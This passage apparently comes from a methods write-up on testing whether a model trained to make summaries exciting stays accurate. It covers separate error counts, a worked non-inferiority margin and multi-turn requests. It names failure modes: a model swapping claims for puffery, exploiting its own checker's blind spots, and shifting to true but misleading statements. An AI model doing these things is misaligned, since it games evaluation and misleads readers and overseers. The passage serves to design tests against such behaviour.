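| The exciting texts report as many of the source's findings as plain texts do | The model replaced claims with puffery |
| People and a checker not used in training score the errors | The model learned its own checker's blind spots |

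The experimenter should then count inventions, inflated claims and omitted caveats separately, and none of them should be more common in the exciting texts than in plain ones from the same model. A combined score could hide a shift from false claims to true but misleading ones, like the one Costello and colleagues saw when they told GPT-4o to be truthful. The plain texts should also be at least as accurate as they were before training, since otherwise a model could pass by becoming equally inaccurate in both tones.

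Testing whether inventions are "no more common" requires a margin set in advance. Suppose the experimenter allows at most 0.1 extra inventions per text and tests 200 sources, and the difference in inventions between the two versions has a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval then extends 0.07 either side of the average difference, so the model passes if it averages no more than about 0.03 extra inventions per text. A model with no true difference between versions would pass about four times in five.

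The test should also include repeated requests to make the text more exciting, since many of the failures in *FIGS* appeared only after several messages.

Requiring equal excitement is fair only when the source contains enough to be excited about. For a dull note like the one about the sleep app, an accurate model may have to write a less exciting paragraph than the company asked for, and the experimenter shouldn't count that as a failure.
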